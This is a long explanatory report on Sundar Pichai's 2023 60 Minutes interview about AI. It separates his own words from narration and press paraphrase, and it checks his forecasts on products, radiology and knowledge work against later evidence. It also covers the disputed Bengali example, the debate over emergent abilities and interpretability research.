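# Sundar Pichai's 2023 60 Minutes interview on AI, jobs and society's readiness

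## What Pichai said on 60 Minutes, and what others said for him

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. On 16 April 2023, *60 Minutes*, a news programme on the American network CBS, broadcast a report on artificial intelligence for which the correspondent Scott Pelley had interviewed Pichai and several of his colleagues. Pichai told Pelley that AI would affect every product, that its makers do not fully understand it, and that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves. News outlets in several countries repeated the remarks over the following days, often in words Pichai had not used. Some of the most quoted lines are Pelley's narration, and others come from short clips that CBS published separately.

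### The months before the broadcast

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It could write essays, poems and computer code on request, and by April it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'* (Prakash, 2023). In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, linked its search engine Bing to a similar chatbot. Google then handled about 90 percent of the world's internet searches, so a rival that answered questions in full sentences threatened its main business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard (since replaced by Gemini), that same February and opened a waiting list for it in March. Bard made a factual mistake in an early public demonstration, and Google's market value fell by $100 billion.

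Alarm about the race was growing too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter, dated 22 March, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write common safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes. They objected to "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to settle such matters. By 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and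 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). Two days later, Fortune (2023) published Pichai's response from the podcast *Hard Fork*. The ideas of a "black box" and of questions too large for a company were already in circulation when Pichai spoke of them on CBS.

### How a chatbot produces its answers

Bard ran on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained this to Pelley by prompting him with "peanut butter and?", to which Pelley replied "Jelly," according to the programme's transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*

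In training, the model takes a passage of real text, assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and compares its prediction with the actual next word. Each error leads to a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned a good deal of grammar, style and fact, because all of them help with prediction. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

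This procedure doesn't look anything up. When Manyika asked Bard about inflation, it recommended five books, and CBS found a few days later that none of them existed. One was *The Inflation Wars*, supposedly by Peter Temin. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) pointed out that Temin is a real MIT economist who has written several books, but not that one. The invented title was a plausible continuation of the text. People in the industry call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

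### What Pichai said on air

CBS posted a transcript of the programme, and the transcription company Rev made another with timestamps. The two agree apart from small differences in wording. Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* is useful because it labels the narrator separately from the people interviewed.

Pichai's broadest forecast was that AI is "going to impact every product across every company". In the edited programme, this comes directly after Manyika says that some occupations will decline, others will grow, and the definitions of more than two-thirds of jobs will change: "Not go away, but change." Pichai's own example was a radiologist who, in five to ten years, would have an AI "collaborator" to sort a morning's hundred cases by seriousness and point out things the doctor might have missed. He also expected AI to make it easy to produce a video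 of someone saying words they never said, and expected "some form of very capable intelligence that can do amazing things" within ten years.

The most often repeated forecast, about knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information), has weaker support. Pelley tells viewers that CBS asked Pichai which jobs would be disrupted and that he answered "knowledge workers". The programme quotes only those two words of his answer. The verb "disrupted" and the list that follows (writers, accountants, architects and, "ironically, software engineers") are Pelley's. Pichai may well have named the same occupations off camera, since Pelley presumably had some basis for the list, but the transcripts do not show whether he did. The radiologist is the only worker whose future Pichai described on camera, and in his description the radiologist keeps the job and gains an assistant.

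In his opening narration, Pelley also credits Pichai with the views that AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows" and that the revolution is coming "faster than you know". Pichai says nothing equivalent to either on air.

By contrast, the diagnoses of AI's problems all come from Pichai himself. He called AI a "black box", meaning a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasons for a given output nobody can fully explain. "You can't quite tell why it said this," he said, adding that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. Pelley asked why Google had then "turned it loose on society", and Pichai replied that he did not think people fully understand the human mind either. Just before this exchange, Pelley's narration says that a Google program learned Bengali without being trained to, a claim that critics disputed within days. Pichai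 also said that every model hallucinated, that nobody in the field had solved the problem, and that whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate".

Pelley asked Pichai whether society was prepared for AI. Pichai said he felt it was not, because there "seems to be a mismatch" between the pace at which institutions think and adapt and the pace of the technology. But he also said he felt "optimistic" because he had seen more people worry about AI early in its life than about any other technology.

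On remedies, Pelley again says more in narration than Pichai does on camera. Near the end, Pelley says Pichai told CBS that society must "quickly adapt", with economic regulation of AI, laws against its abuse and international treaties. No footage of Pichai making these points follows. CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, repeats Pelley's sentence almost unchanged and ends it with "Pichai said".

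The paraphrase had a basis in Pichai's own words. In remarks that Prakash quotes from the interview, Pichai says that "there has to be regulation" and that people who make harmful deepfakes (convincing fake videos) must face consequences. CBS's caption to another clip, on the page CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023), quotes him as saying "I think over time we would need to figure out global frameworks". He also introduces the remark about regulation with "over time", so both statements put the rules at some later date, and Pelley added the urgency of "quickly".

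On air, Pichai said that social scientists, ethicists and philosophers should help develop AI alongside engineers, so that AI systems would be "aligned to human values", and he ended by saying, "It's not for a company to decide." Because the programme runs this straight after the narration about laws and treaties, some reporters combined the two. Fox Business' *Google CEO touts AI as more 'profound' than electricity* describes Pichai as asking for regulations that "align with human values, including morality", and The Independent's *Google chief's ominous warning about AI's threat to humanity* also refers to laws that align with human values. In the transcripts, Pichai is talking about aligning AI systems.

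### Remarks from outside the broadcast

Many news stories opened with Pichai's line that AI keeps him up at night, but neither transcript contains it. It comes from a separate CBS News clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*. The clip's caption includes Pelley's question, "What keeps you up at night around this issue of AI?", but not the reply. Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight*, published by late Sunday evening, New York time, includes the reply. Pichai began with "the urgency to work and deploy it in a beneficial way". He then said that AI could do harm "if deployed wrongly" and that the answers were not all there yet, and finished, "So does that keep me up at night? Absolutely."

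Pichai was therefore losing sleep over both getting the technology out and the harm it could do. The Hindu quoted him on both. The Guardian's *AI Could Be Very Harmful If Left Unregulated, Warns Google Boss* (Milmo, 2023) starts the quotation at the harm, as do reports in the Independent and several other outlets, so their readers saw only his worry about danger.

The comparison with fire and electricity has a similar history. Prakash and Fox Business both quote Pichai as telling *60 Minutes* that AI is more profound than either, but in the transcripts only Pelley mentions fire and electricity, in the opening narration. On air, Pichai calls AI "a very, very profound technology". The longer remark probably comes from another of the clips, since in Prakash's version Pichai adds that AI will one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before", and CBS has a clip whose caption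 says much the same.

There is good evidence that Pichai favoured international agreements on AI, but the claim that he put AI in a class with nuclear weapons rests on a four-word reply. Milmo wrote that he had called for a global framework similar to the treaties on nuclear weapons. In the full article, which Jago News 24 reprinted, Pichai was asked whether frameworks in the style of nuclear arms control could be necessary and said, "We would need that." He never likens AI to nuclear weapons himself in the transcripts or in CBS's captions to the clips. Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations in 60 Minutes interview*, which summarises the clip on this subject, reports his predictions that most countries will come to use AI, that it will affect national security, and that treaties will develop over time. Das (2023) even named the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *AI is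 dangerous, can threaten national security, society needs to adapt*.

### From "impact" to "replace"

Headline writers mostly kept only the pessimistic first half of Pichai's answer on readiness. PYMNTS's headline is "Google CEO Sundar Pichai: World Isn't Prepared For AI", but its article begins by reporting his answer as "Yes and no". The Independent left the optimistic half out of both its headline and its article, and quoted nothing from Pichai about a threat to humanity. *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, also quotes only the "no". Milmo's Guardian article, as reprinted by Jago News 24, gives both halves, but after a much gloomier opening.

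CNBC's story had a wide influence. Elias (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai warns society to brace for impact of A.I. acceleration*, puts "every product of every company" in quotation marks, but Pichai said "across every company" and Pelley, repeating it, said "in every company". The same small misquotation appears in The Hill's *Google CEO says AI will impact 'every product of every company'* (2023) and in several other stories, a sign that their writers were working from one another's reports rather than from the programme.

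Some outlets changed the wording as they retold the story. The Hill at least kept "impact". Geo News' *CEO Sundar Pichai warns threats to jobs, fake news as challenges from AI* attributed the list of occupations to Pichai, including Pelley's word "ironically", and Red Herring put the list in quotation marks as Pichai's own speech. Tech Newsday's *Google CEO warns of AI impact on every product and industry* (2023) reported that AI would "damage" every product and "replace" the jobs of knowledge workers, neither of which Pichai had said on air. Neowin's reporter was one of the few to notice the difference, and told readers that Pichai spoke of an impact on jobs and not necessarily of their loss. The difference matters for judging the forecast, because AI can change what a job consists of without reducing the number of people who do it.

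In Fortune, Fordyce and Murray (2023) focused more on the purpose of the warning than on the warning itself. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* described a worried and normally press-shy company that was trying to "travel the high road" by being open about its product's shortcomings. This reading has some merit. Pichai presented Bard's limited release as a matter of responsibility, and Pelley's narration added that Google was holding back more advanced versions for testing. That was a very favorable explanation of the delay for a company that had fallen behind its rival.

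Publicity explains the interview's timing better than it explains Pichai's opinions, which he had expressed years earlier. He had called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" at Davos in January 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*, and had asked there for international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement. At a Google town hall that year, Prakash recalls, he repeated the comparison and added that fire "kills people, too". He had also already told the Davos audience the story he told Pelley about his childhood in India, when his family waited five years for a telephone.

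## The forecast that AI would change every product and disrupt knowledge workers

The programme's forecasts mix three claims, as news reports also tended to do: that companies will add AI to their products, that AI will change the tasks in jobs, and that employers will need fewer people. A company can add AI to a product without changing anyone's work much, and neither AI in products nor changed tasks would show that jobs are disappearing.

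Pichai clearly made the claim about products on air, but he gave no date and didn't say how large an "impact" would count, so almost any use of AI would satisfy it. His radiologist example is a forecast about tasks, and "five to 10 years from now" dates it to between 2028 and 2033. His view on employment is less clear, because his two-word answer doesn't show whether by disruption he meant new tasks for knowledge workers or layoffs.

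Manyika's forecast that the definitions of two-thirds of jobs would change was also about tasks. He gave no date and no test for deciding when a job's definition has changed, so it is unclear whether a lawyer who now searches documents with a chatbot would count.

### AI in products and firms

Google itself comes close to meeting the forecast about products, having built AI into Search, Gmail, Docs and Android since the interview. In October 2026 Alphabet announced that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

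AI has also changed how Google makes its products. Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. He put the share at well over 30 percent in April 2025 and at 75 percent in April 2026. These are Google's own figures, and they cover only the writing of code. Engineers still decide what to build, check what the AI has written and are responsible for the result.

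Other companies are much further behind. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In the survey period ending 1 November 2026, the share was 25.0 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

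Part of that rise comes from a change of wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", then widened the question to any business function. Under the wider question, the share has risen from about 17 percent to 25 percent in a year. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to follow an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name has so far made little visible difference to the answers.

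AI use varies widely by firm size and industry. Willison calculated from the same survey that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October 2026. In May, nearly 40 percent of businesses in the information sector used it, compared with only about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Reported use is much higher among Finnish firms than American ones, though the two countries' surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), published on 26 November, reports that the Finnish share rose 17 percentage points in a year.

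Firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a longer questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. Pichai's "every company" is therefore still far from literally true, although he set no deadline and AI use keeps rising.

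### The radiologist's assistant

Pichai had in mind the kind of software that ranks scans and flags possible oversights. It learns from a large collection of old scans with known diagnoses. Given a new scan, it calculates a score for how likely the scan is to show, say, a bleed in the brain. The hospital's system then moves high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologist's list, which would otherwise be in order of arrival. The radiologist still reads every scan. The main danger is that an urgent case with a falsely low score can wait longer than it would have without the software.

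The best test of a similar arrangement is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These two functions match the ones Pichai described, except that the software decided how many radiologists would read each scan rather than which scans they would read first.

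With the software, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so a better test is how many women receive a cancer diagnosis between two screenings, since many of those are cancers that the first screening missed. In early 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is good evidence that the software did no worse with far less reading. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the software and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms did not increase.

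MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, two years before the interview, so what Pichai described already existed in some places. His forecast remains uncertain only as to whether it will be ordinary by 2033.

AI assistants have not made radiologists redundant. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were also at record highs. Radiologists spend only part of their day reading images, and when reading gets quicker and cheaper, doctors can order more scans. Radiologists' tasks have changed a lot with no sign yet of job losses, which is how Pichai described the profession on air.

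### Employment since the interview

The simplest figures look worse for white-collar workers in general. US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when the interview aired, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The data come from researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, whose headline figure is a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs.

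That number is larger because it measures the distance from a trend. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, it would now be about 33.4 million instead of about 31.9 million. A different starting year would give a different shortfall. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be causes. They write that most of the missing workers have not lost a job: "They're not being hired in the first place." This fits with low overall unemployment. Gould's *A weakening labor market* puts the rate at 4.0 percent for November 2026, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month.

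*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides the most detailed evidence on hiring. It uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how far a language model could, in principle, take over their tasks, then compare employment across the groups separately for each age band.

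Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10 percent. The exposed jobs now employ 19 percent fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent in July 2025. The gap comes from less hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely to leave or lose them than before.

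Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job loss. These figures are better than the white-collar figures above, perhaps partly because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than others.

There are good reasons to think AI caused at least some of the gap. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

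The main weakness in this evidence is that occupations differ in education. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth. The difference halves to about 9 points once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is about 8 points and could be due to chance. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it will hit graduates' jobs hardest, and adjusting for education will hide part of its effect. The more and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

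Other researchers have found nothing so clear. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses national survey data to compare how fast the mix of occupations is changing now with how fast it changed when computers and the internet arrived. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer 2026 job market for recent graduates, the group that should be most at risk. They found that unemployment in this group did not jump from earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

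Employers mostly report no effect either. Tabarrok writes that when the Census Bureau asked firms, between November 2025 and February 2026, how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

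### The Danish study, and why the results differ

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could identify which workplaces had adopted chatbots, which the American researchers could not. Late in 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release.

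By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found the Stanford pattern in Denmark, where employment of young people in exposed occupations was falling, but it was falling no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

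This is a serious difficulty for the view that the Stanford gap shows AI replacing juniors. If firms were using chatbots to do junior work, those firms should be hiring fewer juniors than firms that don't use them. But the Danish result doesn't settle the matter, because its data stop at the end of 2024, and since then the Stanford gap has grown and the software has improved. A comparison between firms can also miss an effect they all share. A company without an AI system may stop hiring juniors because it expects to buy one, or because a competitor that has one is taking its customers.

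The Stanford comparison has the opposite weakness. It would pick up a market-wide effect of AI, but it also picks up anything else that happened to the same occupations at the same time. The Yale Budget Lab studies the whole workforce, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so even a large change for them would have little effect on a total. The unemployment rate can also miss the change, because a graduate who fails to get an analyst's job and takes one in a shop counts as employed. The results are compatible if AI has so far had little effect on total employment but has made it somewhat harder to start certain careers. The small effect on total employment is fairly well supported, and the effect on new careers is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much of the decline in hiring was caused by AI.

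The Danish survey also comes closest to testing Manyika's two-thirds forecast. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbot, rising to about 17 percent at workplaces that promoted its use. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Among users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. As Manyika expected, tasks were changing well before pay or hours did, but in late 2024 the share of users with new tasks was far below two-thirds, even in highly exposed occupations.

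### Writers, accountants, architects and software engineers

Humlum and Vestergaard's study of 11 Danish occupations covers only some of the workers in the four occupations Pelley named in his narration. It includes accountants, software developers and journalists, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of these groups up to December 2024. It does not include architects, and journalists are only one kind of writer.

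There is more evidence on software engineers. In the first version of the Stanford study, from August 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady. AI now writes most of the new code at Google, so the work has changed. The number of engineers also depends on how much more software people want once it becomes cheaper to make. Firms will need more engineers if demand grows faster than productivity, and fewer if it grows more slowly.

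Economists have begun to argue about AI's effect on their own profession. Jason Furman chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff. In November 2026, he estimated that about ten people with AI could now do much of its analytical work, EconoTimes reports. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built for two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists.

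### What Pichai and Manyika said later

Pichai himself spoke of disruption a month after the broadcast, which gives some support to Pelley's paraphrase. "I do think there are big societal labor market disruptions that will happen," he told The Verge, as quoted in *Google's Sundar Pichai thinks A.I. will spur 'big societal labor market disruptions'* (Prakash, 2023). But in the same interview he pointed out that people had predicted the end of whole job categories twenty years earlier, and that this "hasn't fully played out". He was "willing to almost bet" that in ten years "maybe there are more lawyers". This prediction of growth is hedged, but it is his clearest forecast about the size of a profession because it can be checked by counting lawyers in 2033.

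Pichai sounded slightly less sure in his BBC interview of November 2025. He said AI would "evolve and transition certain jobs" and that there would be areas "where it will impact some jobs", as Burleigh (2025) reports in *As AI wipes jobs, Google CEO Sundar Pichai says it’s up to…*. He said teachers and doctors would still be around, and those who learned to use AI would do better. He also called a chief executive's job "one of the easier things" for AI to take over one day. Pichai still holds that most professions will survive with different tasks, but he accepts that some jobs will go and has never said how many.

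Manyika has changed his position even less. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that in October 2026 he again described some jobs shrinking, others growing and a large share changing. He also mocked forecasts that AI would wipe out half of all jobs in two years: "Well, two years is up. Let's take a look."

He is right that nothing of the kind has happened, but he chose a forecast that is easy to refute. The best-known forecast of this sort came in 2025 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. The 19 percent shortfall that the Stanford researchers found is also in entry-level white-collar work. It is far less than half, covers only one age group and may not be entirely due to AI, but it is in the direction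 Amodei predicted.

### Very capable intelligence within ten years

Pichai forecast that in ten years, by 2033, a very capable intelligence would be doing "amazing things". He didn't say what would count as amazing, but by late 2026 AI was already doing amazing things by any ordinary definition. For example, Furman built a system that wrote a 65-page economics paper about six hours after he gave it a short prompt, although he judged the paper too weak for a mid-level journal.

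In mathematics the results are far stronger. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A computer can check both proofs line by line. Lance Fortnow, who works on such problems, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Pichai's forecast had come true more than six years before its deadline.

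## What "black box" meant, and the mistaken Bengali example

The engineers who build a language model choose its architecture, meaning how its layers of calculation connect, and write its training procedure. They can also print out every one of its internal numbers, of which PaLM, the 2022 Google model behind the programme's Bengali example, had 540 billion. For any prompt, they can replay each multiplication that led to the answer, but they can't work out from that arithmetic why the model gave it. When Bard recommended a book that didn't exist, nobody could look through the calculation and say why it had produced that title and not another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the problem, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

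This is what Pichai meant by a black box, and it has nothing to do with trade secrets. A model whose numbers anyone can download is as much a black box in this sense as one that a company keeps private.

The programme confused the black box problem with emergent abilities, which are skills that a larger model shows, that smaller ones lack, and that nobody set out to train. Pelley calls emergent properties "the most mysterious" of AI's issues and gives the Bengali example, then the film cuts to Pichai talking about the black box. Viewers would naturally take his words as a comment on Bengali, but the CBS News transcript doesn't show what question he was answering. Hallucination is also a separate problem, since a model could be right every time and still be impossible to explain.

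### The Bengali claim

Pelley's narration describes a Google program that adapted by itself when someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then says that with very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". (The sentence about training is another of Pelley's that the press gave to Pichai, for instance in Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?*)

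Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team whom the company had fired in 2021, objected within days. BuzzFeed News reported that she pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which shows that Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the model's training data. The data totaled 780 billion tokens, or word fragments, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Even if each Bengali word took five tokens, that would be 40 million words, or roughly 400 long novels.

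Fox News printed the share as .006 percent, which would be about 47 million tokens. A later audit of the training data supports the higher figure, though Pelley's statement was wrong on either one. For *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), three researchers, two of them at Google, divided PaLM's data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used software to identify the language of each. They found 826,933 passages only in Bengali. Their other counts imply about 2.5 billion passages in total, so Bengali's share was about 0.03 percent. This is a rough check because passages vary in length, but .006 percent would be right only if the Bengali passages were less than a fifth as long as the average.

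Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had learned to translate and answer questions "on its own", without being trained to do either. This is a much better claim than the one on television, and it is partly true, because Google never gave PaLM translation as a training task.

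PaLM's training data did contain translations. Briakou and colleagues found 43,046 unintentionally included pairs of matching Bengali and English sentences. At Google's developer conference in 2022, Pichai had said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". He may not have known this was wrong, since their audit came a year later. The researchers checked the software they used to find the pairs by hand only on French, and it probably made more mistakes on Bengali, but Pichai's claim would be true only if the software was wrong about every pair.

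In the audit, the researchers also tested PaLM's translation of 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia, scoring its English by its overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With five sample translations in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali and 47.2 from French. When translating from English into Bengali with no samples and the usual form of prompt, it answered in the wrong language about a third of the time. Five samples eliminated this problem, so Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference. Mitchell's explanation was that the prompt draws out Bengali the model has already learned, and five sentences are certainly too few to teach a language. But "all of Bengali" covers far more than a thousand encyclopedia sentences, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reasonably asked how anyone had tested that claim.

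PaLM's ability to translate Bengali was still remarkable. An ordinary French–English translation system in the same study learned from about 40 million sentence pairs, nearly a thousand times as many as PaLM had for Bengali. To test how much the accidental translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without them. In a model with 1 billion internal numbers, removing them cut the average score for translating four major European languages into English from 12.5 to 5.1. In a model with 8 billion, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model evidently learned more from text that was not a translation of anything. Nobody repeated the experiment on the full PaLM, but if the trend continued, most of its ability to translate came from something other than ready-made examples. How a model matches up two languages that appear mostly separately in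 its training text is a more interesting question about the black box than how it could learn a language from no data.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The programme didn't show that Bengali translation was an emergent ability in the researchers' sense, because it never showed a smaller model failing at it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If harmless skills can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too, which is why the pause letter objected to "emergent capabilities".

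Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied later in the month of the broadcast with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. Steady progress on single digits then looks like this:

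| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column stays near zero and then shoots up, while the right-hand column falls evenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same contrast when they re-marked real sums by GPT-3 models to give credit for nearly right answers. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking. They also looked at the abilities that other researchers had listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

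Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking could disguise gradual progress, and had found that small models were improving on a finer measure while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, and in practice they have a point. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a model can become useful quite suddenly even if it has been improving steadily. The finer measure helps with forecasting only if somebody thinks to apply it to the right skill beforehand.

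More recent work has found jumps that the marking can't explain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of small open models that their developers had saved at intervals during training. The models came in five sizes, with ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next number, which can rise gradually as the model improves. Instead, it stayed very low for much of the training and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. When it jumped varied randomly from run to run. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, but all the models of the two largest sizes did.

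Baherwani and colleagues also found an understandable explanation for this ability, which had looked mysterious from outside. A part of the model called attention determines which earlier words feed into each prediction. At the leap, several attention components went from spreading their weight almost evenly to picking out the earlier number that mattered. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version could do most of the task too.

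These models were more than a thousand times smaller than PaLM, and their leaps occurred during training, whereas Wei and Schaeffer were arguing about differences between model sizes. Both sides may be partly right. Much of the 2022 evidence probably resulted from harsh scoring, but models do learn some skills abruptly, and larger ones tend to learn them sooner.

### How far researchers have opened the box

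Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal parts, as Baherwani and colleagues did for repetition, is called interpretability. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the team's usual approach in two steps. They first look for features, the building blocks of the model's calculations that a person can understand. One feature might be active whenever the text concerns France, for example. They then work out the circuits, meaning how the features combine to produce an answer. To test an explanation, researchers can suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes as expected.

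This is slow work. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that it took a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, whereas modern models produce thousands of words of reasoning on a hard problem. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that his team at Google DeepMind, part of Pichai's own company, had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on narrower problems whose solutions it could test on current models.

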